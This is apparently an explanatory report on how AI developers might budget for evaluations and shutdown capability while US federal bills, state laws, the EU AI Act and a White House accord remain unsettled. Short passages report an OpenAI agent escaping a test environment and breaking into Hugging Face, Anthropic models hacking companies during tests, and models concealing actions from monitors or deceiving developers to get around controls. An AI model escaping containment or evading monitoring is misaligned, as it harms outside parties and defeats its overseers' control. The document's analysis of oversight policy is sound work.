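# Budgeting for AI safety engineering before the rules are settled

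## What must be funded before the law is settled

Safety engineering is the technical and organisational work that makes an AI system less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing models, monitoring them in use and keeping the means to stop them. Companies that build advanced AI decide each year how much of this work to pay for. They must set their 2027 budgets while the US Congress considers several bills that would make parts of the work compulsory. The bills differ on which parts would be compulsory and who would check them.

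According to *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), lawmakers have reached no clear consensus on which ideas could go into a final federal law, and have not agreed on whether it should displace state laws on the same matter (preemption). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act rely instead on independent verification organisations (IVOs), which the government would license to assess developers. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hosting government evaluators and paying an outside verifier are different expenses, so a developer cannot make one compliance purchase now that will satisfy whichever bill passes.

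Evaluation reporting is one of the two budget items that matter most here. It means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and giving the results to a regulator, an auditor or the public. For example, a team might test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or whether it hides its actions from monitoring software, and then write up the results so that an outsider can check them.

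Shutdown capability, popularly called a "kill switch", is the maintained technical ability to slow, restrict, suspend or stop a model that is in use. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a company to be able to stop inference (the running of a model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider gentler measures, such as throttling the model, disabling one of its abilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Shutdown capability needs funding every year because an earlier version is useful only if somebody has kept it in working order.

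### How a bill becomes a duty

A bill starts when a member of Congress introduces it and goes to one or more committees. Many go no further. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) follows a package of AI bills, eleven of which cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September, none had reached the House floor. If both chambers do pass a bill, they must agree on identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research office. A bill that has not become law by the end of a two-year Congress expires, and its supporters have to start again (Library of Congress, 2020). The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

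The president's signature makes the bill law, but engineers often need more detail before they can build to it. An agency then writes the detailed requirements through rulemaking, normally by publishing a draft, taking public comments and issuing a final rule. Technical standards, which set out how to run a test or what counts as a working shutdown, may arrive with the rule or after it. Enforcement comes last, with inspections and fines.

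Congress deliberately leaves details for agencies to settle later, so that it can concentrate on "big picture" issues (Congressional Research Service, 2021) instead of debating every technical point. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, counts this as a strength of the FRONTIER Act because capabilities and good practice keep changing, and a statute full of technical standards could not keep up. He is probably right about the statute, but the delay burdens whoever has to start building before the rule exists.

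The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, shows how little an engineer can take from a statute alone. Its central test is whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines, in effect, as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would be hard to write a test plan from that definition. The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they assess and reduce such risks. Large developers would have to publish a framework and hire an auditor within a year of enactment, regardless of when the department issues its rule. They would therefore have about six months with the final requirements if the department is on time, and less if it is late.

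Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the rule requiring shutdown capability is due 90 days after enactment, but the government's voluntary standards for shutting a model down are not due until day 180. A developer could have to comply for three months before there is any official guidance on how to do so.

### Whether, when, whom and what

When the law is uncertain, developers may not know whether a rule will come, when it will come, whom it will cover or what it will require. They may know the answer to one of these questions but not to another.

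It is unclear whether the AI Kill Switch Act will become law. In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its Democratic sponsor wants a vote before 3 January. Without one, the bill has to start again in the next Congress, where he will hold a leadership post and his party will have the majority. A Republican president could still veto it.

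The uncertainty about the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) has mostly been about timing. Congress passed it in 2022, and the statute itself requires operators in sectors such as energy and finance to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but this core duty does not yet bind anyone. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a draft rule in April 2024, missed its September 2026 target for the final rule, and sent that rule to the White House for review on 1 October. It was still there on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date, close to five years after the law passed. CISA is also the agency that would have 90 days to write the shutdown rule. One slow rule does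 not prove that the next will be slow, and CIRCIA reaches far more companies than any frontier AI bill would, but it is risky to budget as if CISA were certain to meet the 90-day deadline.

Who a law covers can remain unsettled even after it passes. As written, the AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. But the agency would have to update both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, so a company that earns $300 million from its model is outside the bill today and cannot count on remaining so. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the agency raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so a company below the thresholds would normally reach them only by growing.

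Even a change to one definition in a rule can change the engineering needed to comply. In June the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act published a discussion draft that would have made developers report "critical safety incidents". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, notes that the term did not include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The bill introduced in July does include it. A company that had designed its incident logs around the June wording would have had to add a way to detect and record deception a month later.

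The two budget items are not equally uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine sets of rules and commitments for frontier AI and found that all of them call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce the model's risks. Requirements for outside evaluation were much less stable. California's legislators added one to their bill in July 2025 but removed it from the final text, New York's also dropped theirs, and Illinois made outside evaluation mandatory. CSIS concluded from evidence up to June 2026 that shutdown duties had lost support, but the AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July. In-house testing therefore looks fairly safe to fund, while a confident judgement that lawmakers have abandoned a duty can be out of date within weeks.

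### Three reasons to spend

A developer might pay for safety engineering because the law requires it, because it prevents harm, or because customers, insurers and investors insist on it. Only the first reason depends on the legislature, so the other two would be just as strong if every pending bill expired on 3 January.

The legal reason is the easiest to quantify. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a ceiling of $1 million per violation per day for that bill's reporting duties. These fines apply only if the bills pass, but the executive branch can act without waiting for Congress. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how export controls forced Anthropic to remove public access to two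 of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, before the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. No new AI statute was involved, and members of both parties questioned the legal basis, but Anthropic still needed a way to cut off access. The directive was aimed at people who are not US citizens, so finer control over who can use a model might allow a narrower response to such an order.

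The risk of harm is a separate reason to fund safety work early, because a law can fail to cover it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. In the same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Broadband Breakfast observed that the bill might not cover the OpenAI breach, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, because the bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to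 systems that a company offers to others. Arguably the testing exclusion would not apply, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agent had escaped from one, but the model's unreleased status would still be a problem. A developer that built only what the bill requires could therefore leave itself open to a similar breach.

Both companies' incidents also happened during evaluations. Testing for dangerous abilities is dangerous when the test environment leaks, so evaluation budgets have to include money for containment.

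Customers have begun to ask for some of this work even where no law requires it. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says some companies already seek kill-switch terms in their contracts with AI vendors because they cannot control a system that runs on the vendor's machines and want to be able to stop it. She describes legislation as sometimes only the minimum. This is one lawyer's account, without figures, so it shows that the demand exists but not how large it is. Insurers and investors could also lose money from the same incidents, and they can make test results a condition of cover or capital whether or not Congress acts. A developer can look for this demand in its own contracts and renewal talks, so it is easier to measure than a bill's chances of passing.

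One piece of work often serves all three purposes. It still helps to record which one justifies each budget line, because a line needed to prevent harm or meet a signed contract should stay in the budget if a bill fails, while one needed only to comply with the bill perhaps should not.

### How the problem changes with the size of the company

A law on frontier developers (companies that train models above a size set by the law, often more than 10^26 computing operations) will almost certainly cover the largest laboratories. The July FRONTIER text has a top tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, and only that tier would need continuing assessment by an IVO. The largest laboratories are mostly uncertain about what the law will require and when. They also face demands that come before any statute. Hashim and colleagues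 report that a White House body has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

Budgeting is hardest for a mid-sized developer, because it may not know whether the rules will apply to it. Under the July FRONTIER text, a company that has trained a frontier model becomes a "large" developer once it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It would then have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The AI Kill Switch Act as written would require nothing of the company if it earned less than $500 million from its model last year, but one good year of sales could change that. Some costs also do not shrink with the company. Designing a test for whether a model helps with biological weapons takes much the same expertise whether the model has a thousand customers or a hundred million.

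According to Saxena, a company that only uses other firms' models would have the lightest duties under the FRONTIER Act. Bhargava reads the shutdown bill as aimed at model developers and the first layer of firms that build systems on those developers' models. The bill extends to anyone who operates a system that incorporates a covered model and offers that system to others, so a software company that earned $500 million from such a product could fall under it without having trained a model.

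For everyone else in this group, it makes sense to spend on staying in operation when another company's model is shut down. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer that received an emergency order would have to notify its users only "to the extent practicable", and an appeal would not suspend the order. A business that runs its customer service or document review on one vendor's model therefore needs contract terms on notice, a way to disconnect the model, and a fallback. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, filed a federal lawsuit over the export controls.

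## Listing the rules in force, the promises made and the bills proposed

A safety budget starts from a list that sorts every rule, promise and bill by its legal force. Rules in force bind a developer today, commitments are public promises that are not legally binding, and proposals may never bind anyone. The same requirement can appear in all three groups. An outside safety audit, for example, is required by law in Illinois, promised in a White House accord and proposed in several bills. A developer that lists all three as "audit requirement" may pay for the same work more than once, or treat a promise as if a regulator could enforce it.

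Each entry needs a status, a coverage test, the kind of duty, the time to comply, the top penalty and the effect on state law. It also needs a version and the date someone last checked it. The FRONTIER Act has a July text and a November revision that treat state law very differently, so an entry labeled only "FRONTIER Act" could support two different budgets.

### Laws already enacted

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the AI evaluation group METR, describes two tiers. A company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Reports are normally due within 15 days, or within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A frontier developer that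 had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

SB 53 can also make a voluntary promise binding, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. If the framework promises an outside audit of every new model, the developer must pay for audits that the law would not otherwise require. Whoever sets the budget should therefore read the framework before the company publishes it.

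New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it will apply for the whole coming budget year. It requires a more detailed framework than the California law and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but Kodama and Chen describe it as otherwise quite similar. The law as amended allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that already complies in California, the main new expense is probably reporting incidents quickly, since somebody has to be able to recognise one and write it up over a weekend.

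The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois SB 315, alongside the California and New York laws, as enacted legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois adds a yearly independent compliance audit, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam says in *United States* that those audits begin in 2028. The audit fee belongs in the 2028 budget, although an auditor will probably want records that the developer has to start keeping in 2027. Tam also mentions a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

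The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, starting at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties apply to models deployed in the EU unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but they must then show that they comply by other means. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They say enforcement starts in August 2026. The Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A preemption clause in an American bill cannot affect the Act.

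An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its own AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. But a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a statute, so SB 53 stays in the first group until a court blocks it, California changes it or Congress overrides it.

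### The White House Accord

The main commitment on the list is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press names the signatories as the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a single page with four layers of control:

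- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The Accord does not support writing these promises into law at once. It allows only that this may make sense "over time".

The most pressing deadline is 31 December, for hiring an external safety auditor. For the six signatories, that is an expense for this year's budget. Other developers have promised nothing, but their position is less certain because, as Crowell & Moring point out, the Accord purports to represent everyone "training and deploying frontier models". A company outside the six that misses the deadline breaks no law, though it may have to explain why it has no auditor to customers whose other suppliers have one.

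On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its report is due at the start of February 2027 and could lead to new commitments, so a developer that closes its 2027 budget in December should plan to review this part of the list then.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. It would be unwise to budget as if the meetings will soon produce a common audit standard. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

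An executive order of 2 June sets out another voluntary arrangement. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a framework in which developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. A developer that takes part should still list the arrangement as a commitment, because it can delay a release.

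### The bills

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) has the highest daily fines among the proposals, but also provisions that soften them. Under the U.S. House text, a minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider good-faith efforts to comply and voluntary disclosure when setting fines. Early work could therefore have some legal value even if it did not match the final rule exactly. The bill would leave state AI laws in place, but would shield the information companies submit from state freedom-of-information laws.

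The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has been with the U.S. House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology since 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says that, besides the frameworks, audits and IVO assessments for larger companies, the July version would require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department. Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and Commerce could renew the final order on a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

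The July text and the November revision differ most over preemption. The July text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. Under the revised summary Trahan published on 19 November, the federal law would be a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the bill would stand. The full revised text had not appeared by 29 November.

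A developer might eventually replace its state reporting with federal reporting under the July text, but could have to do both under the November revision. It is also unclear who would decide which law is more protective. The result could depend on whether the laws are compared as a whole or clause by clause, since New York might have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but a narrower definition of an incident. Until there is a final text, a developer should not include any savings from preemption in its budget.

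The bills also conflict with one another. The July FRONTIER text would make Commerce's emergency orders the only way for any federal body to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security its own power to order a shutdown after an incident. Congress could not pass both without reconciling these powers, so a developer can't get its worst case by adding up the duties in every bill.

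The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced an outline on 19 November that includes safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. It would let states adopt stronger protections. Don Beyer, one of the three sponsors, said they were still seeking input on the text. Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the later discussion draft would take 18 months to start, so most of the bill's costs would fall in 2028 or later even if it passed early in 2027.

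The approval requirement in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act probably affects a budget more than the IVO's fee does, because a company earns nothing from a finished model while waiting for approval. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already backed independent monitors working inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every company to have them.

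Anthropic has circulated a draft bill called AEGIS. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, with regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. The government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also override some state laws. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

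The draft may no longer reflect everything Anthropic wants. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the outline includes independent evaluators with "employee-like access" and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor.

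Three other proposals are worth watching. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast.

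The table shows the status of each rule, promise and bill as of 5 December 2026. A dash marks a point that a developer's lawyers should settle before the developer commits money based on it.

| Text and status | Coverage | Kind of duty | Time to comply | Top penalty | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IN FORCE OR ENACTED* | | | | | |
| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | 10^26 operations; "large" if revenue also exceeds $500M | Framework, incident reports, internal-use risk summaries | Now; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1M per violation | Is a state law |
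| New York RAISE Act: enacted | Similar to California | More detailed framework, incident reports | From 1 January 2027; incidents in 72 hours | $1M, then $3M for later violations | Is a state law |
| Illinois SB 315: enacted | Frontier developers | Framework, incident reports, yearly audit | Audits from 2028 | – | Is a state law |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: in force | 10^25 operations, if deployed in the EU | Risk management, testing, outside evaluation, incident reports | Now; incidents in 2 to 15 days | 3% of turnover or €15M, whichever is higher | None |
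| *PROMISED* | | | | | |
| White House Accord: signed 29 September 2026 | Six signatories | Internal controls and checks, external auditor, board committee | Auditor by 31 December 2026 | None | None |
| *PROPOSED* | | | | | |
| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917: in House committee | Over $100M of computing and at least $500M revenue from the system | Shutdown capability, incident reports | Rule due 90 days after enactment; incidents in 15 days | $2M a day; $20M a day for defying an order | Leaves state AI laws in place |
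| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, July text: in two House committees | Over 10^26 operations; large: over $50M revenue and at least $1B AI spending in three years; very large: over $5B and at least $10B | Model and incident reports; then framework and audit; then IVO | Agency rules due in 180 days; framework and auditor within a year | $1M per violation per day; $10M for defying an order | Displaces state rules in three areas |
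| FRONTIER Act, November revision: summary published | Tiers to confirm in the full text | IVO assessment, no binding federal safety standards | – | $1M per violation per day for reporting duties | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act: discussion draft | Frontier laboratories | Framework, incident reports, government evaluators | Mostly 18 months | Civil penalties | Stronger state laws survive |
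| MONITOR Act: Senate proposal | Developers of advanced models | IVO assessment, approval before release | – | – | Stronger state laws survive |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft: private draft | Very large models, plus over $500M a year from AI or over $1B a year on AI research | Testing, safety plans, incident reports, outside evaluation | – | – | Overrides some state laws |

The figures in the penalty column can't be compared directly because some apply per violation and others per day. Suppose a company commits one violation and leaves it uncorrected for 30 days. The maximum penalty would be $1 million in California if the state counted it as a single violation, $30 million under the July FRONTIER text and $60 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. A regulator would rarely impose the full amount, but daily fines make slow repairs much more expensive.

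### Running the coverage tests on an invented developer

The worked examples from here on use an invented developer with invented figures. The developer has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, using $150 million of computing. Its revenue last year was $600 million, of which $480 million came from that model. It has spent $2.5 billion on AI development over three years.

SB 53 covers this developer in full. The model passes the 10^26 test, and revenue of $600 million exceeds the $500 million line for a large frontier developer. The law counts the whole company's revenue, including revenue from other products. If sales later fell below $500 million, the developer would leave the large tier but would still have to report incidents. New York's law is similar enough that the developer should plan for its 72-hour deadline from 1 January. It should also plan tentatively for the Illinois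 audit in 2028 while its lawyers check the Illinois definitions. If it offers the model in Europe, the EU duties apply as well, since the model is at least ten times the EU threshold.

The AI Kill Switch Act also has a $500 million revenue threshold, but it counts only revenue from the covered system. The developer's $480 million would have to grow by a little over 4% to reach it. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the developer would have some warning. If the model's sales reached $500 million this year and the bill were law, the duty would begin next January.

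That $480 million figure may be too low. The bill counts gross revenue "from such technology" and includes the revenue of affiliates. The developer's other $120 million might come partly from products that run on the same model. If a regulator attributed a sixth of it to the model, the developer would already be over the threshold. Its finance team should write down how it divides revenue between products before anyone has a reason to dispute the method.

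Whether a model meets the computing test can also change, because the bill values the computing at the "prevailing market price" of cloud services, as determined by the department, rather than at what the developer paid. If the computing costs $150 million at today's cloud prices and the department applies current prices each year, a one-third fall in those prices would take the model out of the definition. The department could also bring the developer under the bill by changing the definitions. It would have to consider whether to cover companies that could advance AI capabilities in cybersecurity or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters, so a developer whose model is unusually good at hacking should not rely on being $20 million below the revenue threshold.

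Under the July FRONTIER text, the developer falls in the large tier, with 12 times the required revenue and two and a half times the required AI spending. It has about an eighth of the revenue and a quarter of the spending required for the very large tier. It would therefore need a published framework and a yearly audit, but not an IVO.

Anthropic's June draft framework is harder to apply. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models that earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The invented developer would be covered if more than $20 million of its other revenue also comes from AI. Its spending averages about $833 million a year, but if it has been rising, the latest year could be above $1 billion. The SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals should stay on the developer's list as possible duties until it can check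 its figures against their coverage definitions.

The developer is not one of the Accord's six signatories, so the Accord does not bind it. Most of the legal work it is certain to have in 2027 therefore comes from the states and perhaps the EU. Its budget should show how far it is from each threshold, not just whether it is covered, because it could cross a threshold much more easily from 4% below than from 88% below.

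### Duties that recur and duties that appear once

| Duty | In force or enacted | Promised | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework or policy | California, New York, Illinois, EU | Accord | FRONTIER, SAFE AI, AEGIS |
| Incident reports to government | California, New York, Illinois, EU | – | Kill Switch, FRONTIER, SAFE AI, AEGIS |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Illinois from 2028, EU | Accord | FRONTIER, SAFE AI, MONITOR, AEGIS |
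| Whistleblower protection | California, Connecticut, EU | – | AEGIS |
| Power for US authorities to halt or block a model | – | – | Kill Switch, FRONTIER, SAFE AI, MONITOR, AEGIS, American AI Security Act |
| Approval or government review before release | – | – | MONITOR, American AI Security Act |
| Maintained shutdown capability | – | – | Kill Switch only |
| Government evaluators inside the company | – | – | SAFE AI only |
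| Independent board committee on safety | – | Accord only | – |

Nearly all of these texts include frameworks and incident reports, consistent with the consensus CSIS found on published frameworks. But fewer people reached this view independently than the number of texts suggests, because some texts borrow from others. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act includes many principles of the Accord and the state laws, and according to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft borrows language from California. This overlap helps with budgeting, whatever it implies about political support, because one piece of work is more likely to satisfy several texts.

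A developer can use a single incident process for several laws if it is built for the shortest deadline that applies, but the process must record more than any one law requires. The AI Kill Switch Act would count a model's concealment of its actions from a monitoring system as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. Other texts require some reports only when actual harm has occurred. A log limited to injuries would therefore miss events that the bill covers.

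Only the AI Kill Switch Act would directly require companies to maintain a shutdown capability. But the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft would each let an official or a judge order a company to stop using or offering a model, and the company would need the technical means to obey. Government evaluators inside the company are a more speculative expense, because Schiff and Amodei also want evaluators or monitors there but want them to be independent.

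## Judging which rules will come, and when

The list of rules and bills shows what each bill would require. For each duty, a budget also needs the probability that it becomes law within the planning period and the date it would take effect. A rough number is more useful than the word "likely", because two managers can agree that a rule is likely while one means 55% and the other 90%.

Forecasting which duties will become law is better than forecasting which bills will pass. Legislators copy provisions between bills, drop them in negotiations and bring them back, so a duty can reappear after the bill that first contained it has failed. The question should also be precise enough to settle later, such as "Will a federal law enacted by 5 June 2028 require some developers to maintain a shutdown capability?" A forecaster can start from how often similar proposals have succeeded, adjust for what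 is known about this Congress, and revise the estimate as events happen.

### The shutdown duty and the outside audit since 2024

Both duties appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. According to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a developer would have needed the means to carry out a full shutdown before it began training a covered model, and would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. An amendment moved the first audit, a large expense, from 2028 to 2026.

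Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on size thresholds but drops the shutdown duty and the compulsory audit. A forecaster who took the veto message at face value would have expected the thresholds to change and the duties to survive.

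CSIS concluded that the shutdown duty, which it calls one of SB 1047's most controversial provisions, had lost support, because none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included it and European negotiators had never seriously considered one. But on 23 July, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a federal version with a Republican co-sponsor. By October another Republican, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, also supported a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. By then, Oregon's governor had told officials to consider one for certain AI systems the state buys.

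CSIS had described the state bills correctly, but it would have been a mistake to treat the trend as a forecast, because no one could have predicted the Hugging Face breach from it. The duty has come back only as a bill, though, and that bill could still fail, as SB 1047 did after reaching the governor.

Legislators changed direction on audits more often. In California, they briefly added an audit requirement to SB 53, a month after a report commissioned by Newsom proposed outside evaluations. New York's legislators dropped their audit requirement after what CSIS describes as fierce opposition. On audits, both laws require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside assessor. It would still have been a mistake to rule out compulsory audits at that point, because Illinois legislators later backed one. A Michigan bill also contains a compulsory audit but is not close to passing.

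Four state bills that included a compulsory audit at some stage have reached a governor, but only the Illinois bill made the audit law. Four cases are too few to tell whether the true rate is 10% or 60%. But they show that legislators can remove an audit late, so the version of a bill that leaves committee is weak evidence about the final text.

### Errors about dates

Colorado's AI Act covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, not frontier models, but it shows how far a date can move after a law has passed. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024. Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado's Repeal And Replacement* gives its original start date as 1 February 2026, later postponed to June. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while a lawsuit continued. Legislators introduced a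 replacement on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), so the original act never took effect.

The replacement dropped the duty of care, the risk management programme and the impact assessments. It kept the documentation and notice requirements, which take effect on 1 January 2027. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that xAI's legal challenge could delay that date. The attorney general has until the same day to write rules explaining one of the required disclosures, so companies might not get the explanation until the day they have to comply.

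Companies had better signals of what was coming than the date in the statute. National Law Review's *Colorado's New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) recounts that, before signing the act, Governor Polis publicly asked the legislature to revisit it. In autumn 2025 he convened a working group, and the legislature adopted the group's framework largely intact. By the following spring, that framework was a much better guide to what companies would have to build than the law then on the books.

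The length of a duty can change as well as its start date. The executive order of 2 June 2026 set the government's early access to a frontier model at 30 days, but the legal news site Mondaq reported that earlier drafts had set it at 90. If the invented developer's next model would earn as much as its present one, $480 million a year or about $1.3 million a day, a 90-day delay would postpone about $118 million of revenue and a 30-day delay about $39 million. The order also made the arrangement voluntary, although a senior White House adviser had talked of releasing future models only after they had been "proven safe".

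Ten days later (12 June, according to CSIS), the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The 2 June order had rejected compulsory licensing, but that did not prevent the controls, which rest on separate powers. No pending bill had proposed such a restriction, so a developer tracking only legislation would have had no warning.

### What the available evidence is worth

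Forecasts usually start with a base rate, meaning how often similar proposals have succeeded. Most federal bills fail. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* covers two bills to ban superintelligence, H.R. 10538 and S. 5493. Each chamber numbers its bills in order, so this Congress had introduced about 16,000 by late September. Recent Congresses have each enacted a few hundred laws. If this one enacts 300, fewer than 2% of its bills will have succeeded. The law firm Steptoe's tracker (2025) listed one enacted federal AI law in December 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

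States pass a larger share of their AI bills. Broadband Breakfast reported that a tech industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12%. That count covers AI bills of every kind, and most were presumably easier to pass than duties on the largest developers.

These rates suit a single obscure bill. They understate the chance that *some* federal law will contain a given duty, because several bills propose similar duties and a provision can pass inside a larger bill. Lau and colleagues note that in July the House passed an annual defence bill that would create an AI incident reporting programme within the Pentagon. A developer should therefore check the big year-end bills for duties that would apply to it, as well as following the bills named after those duties.

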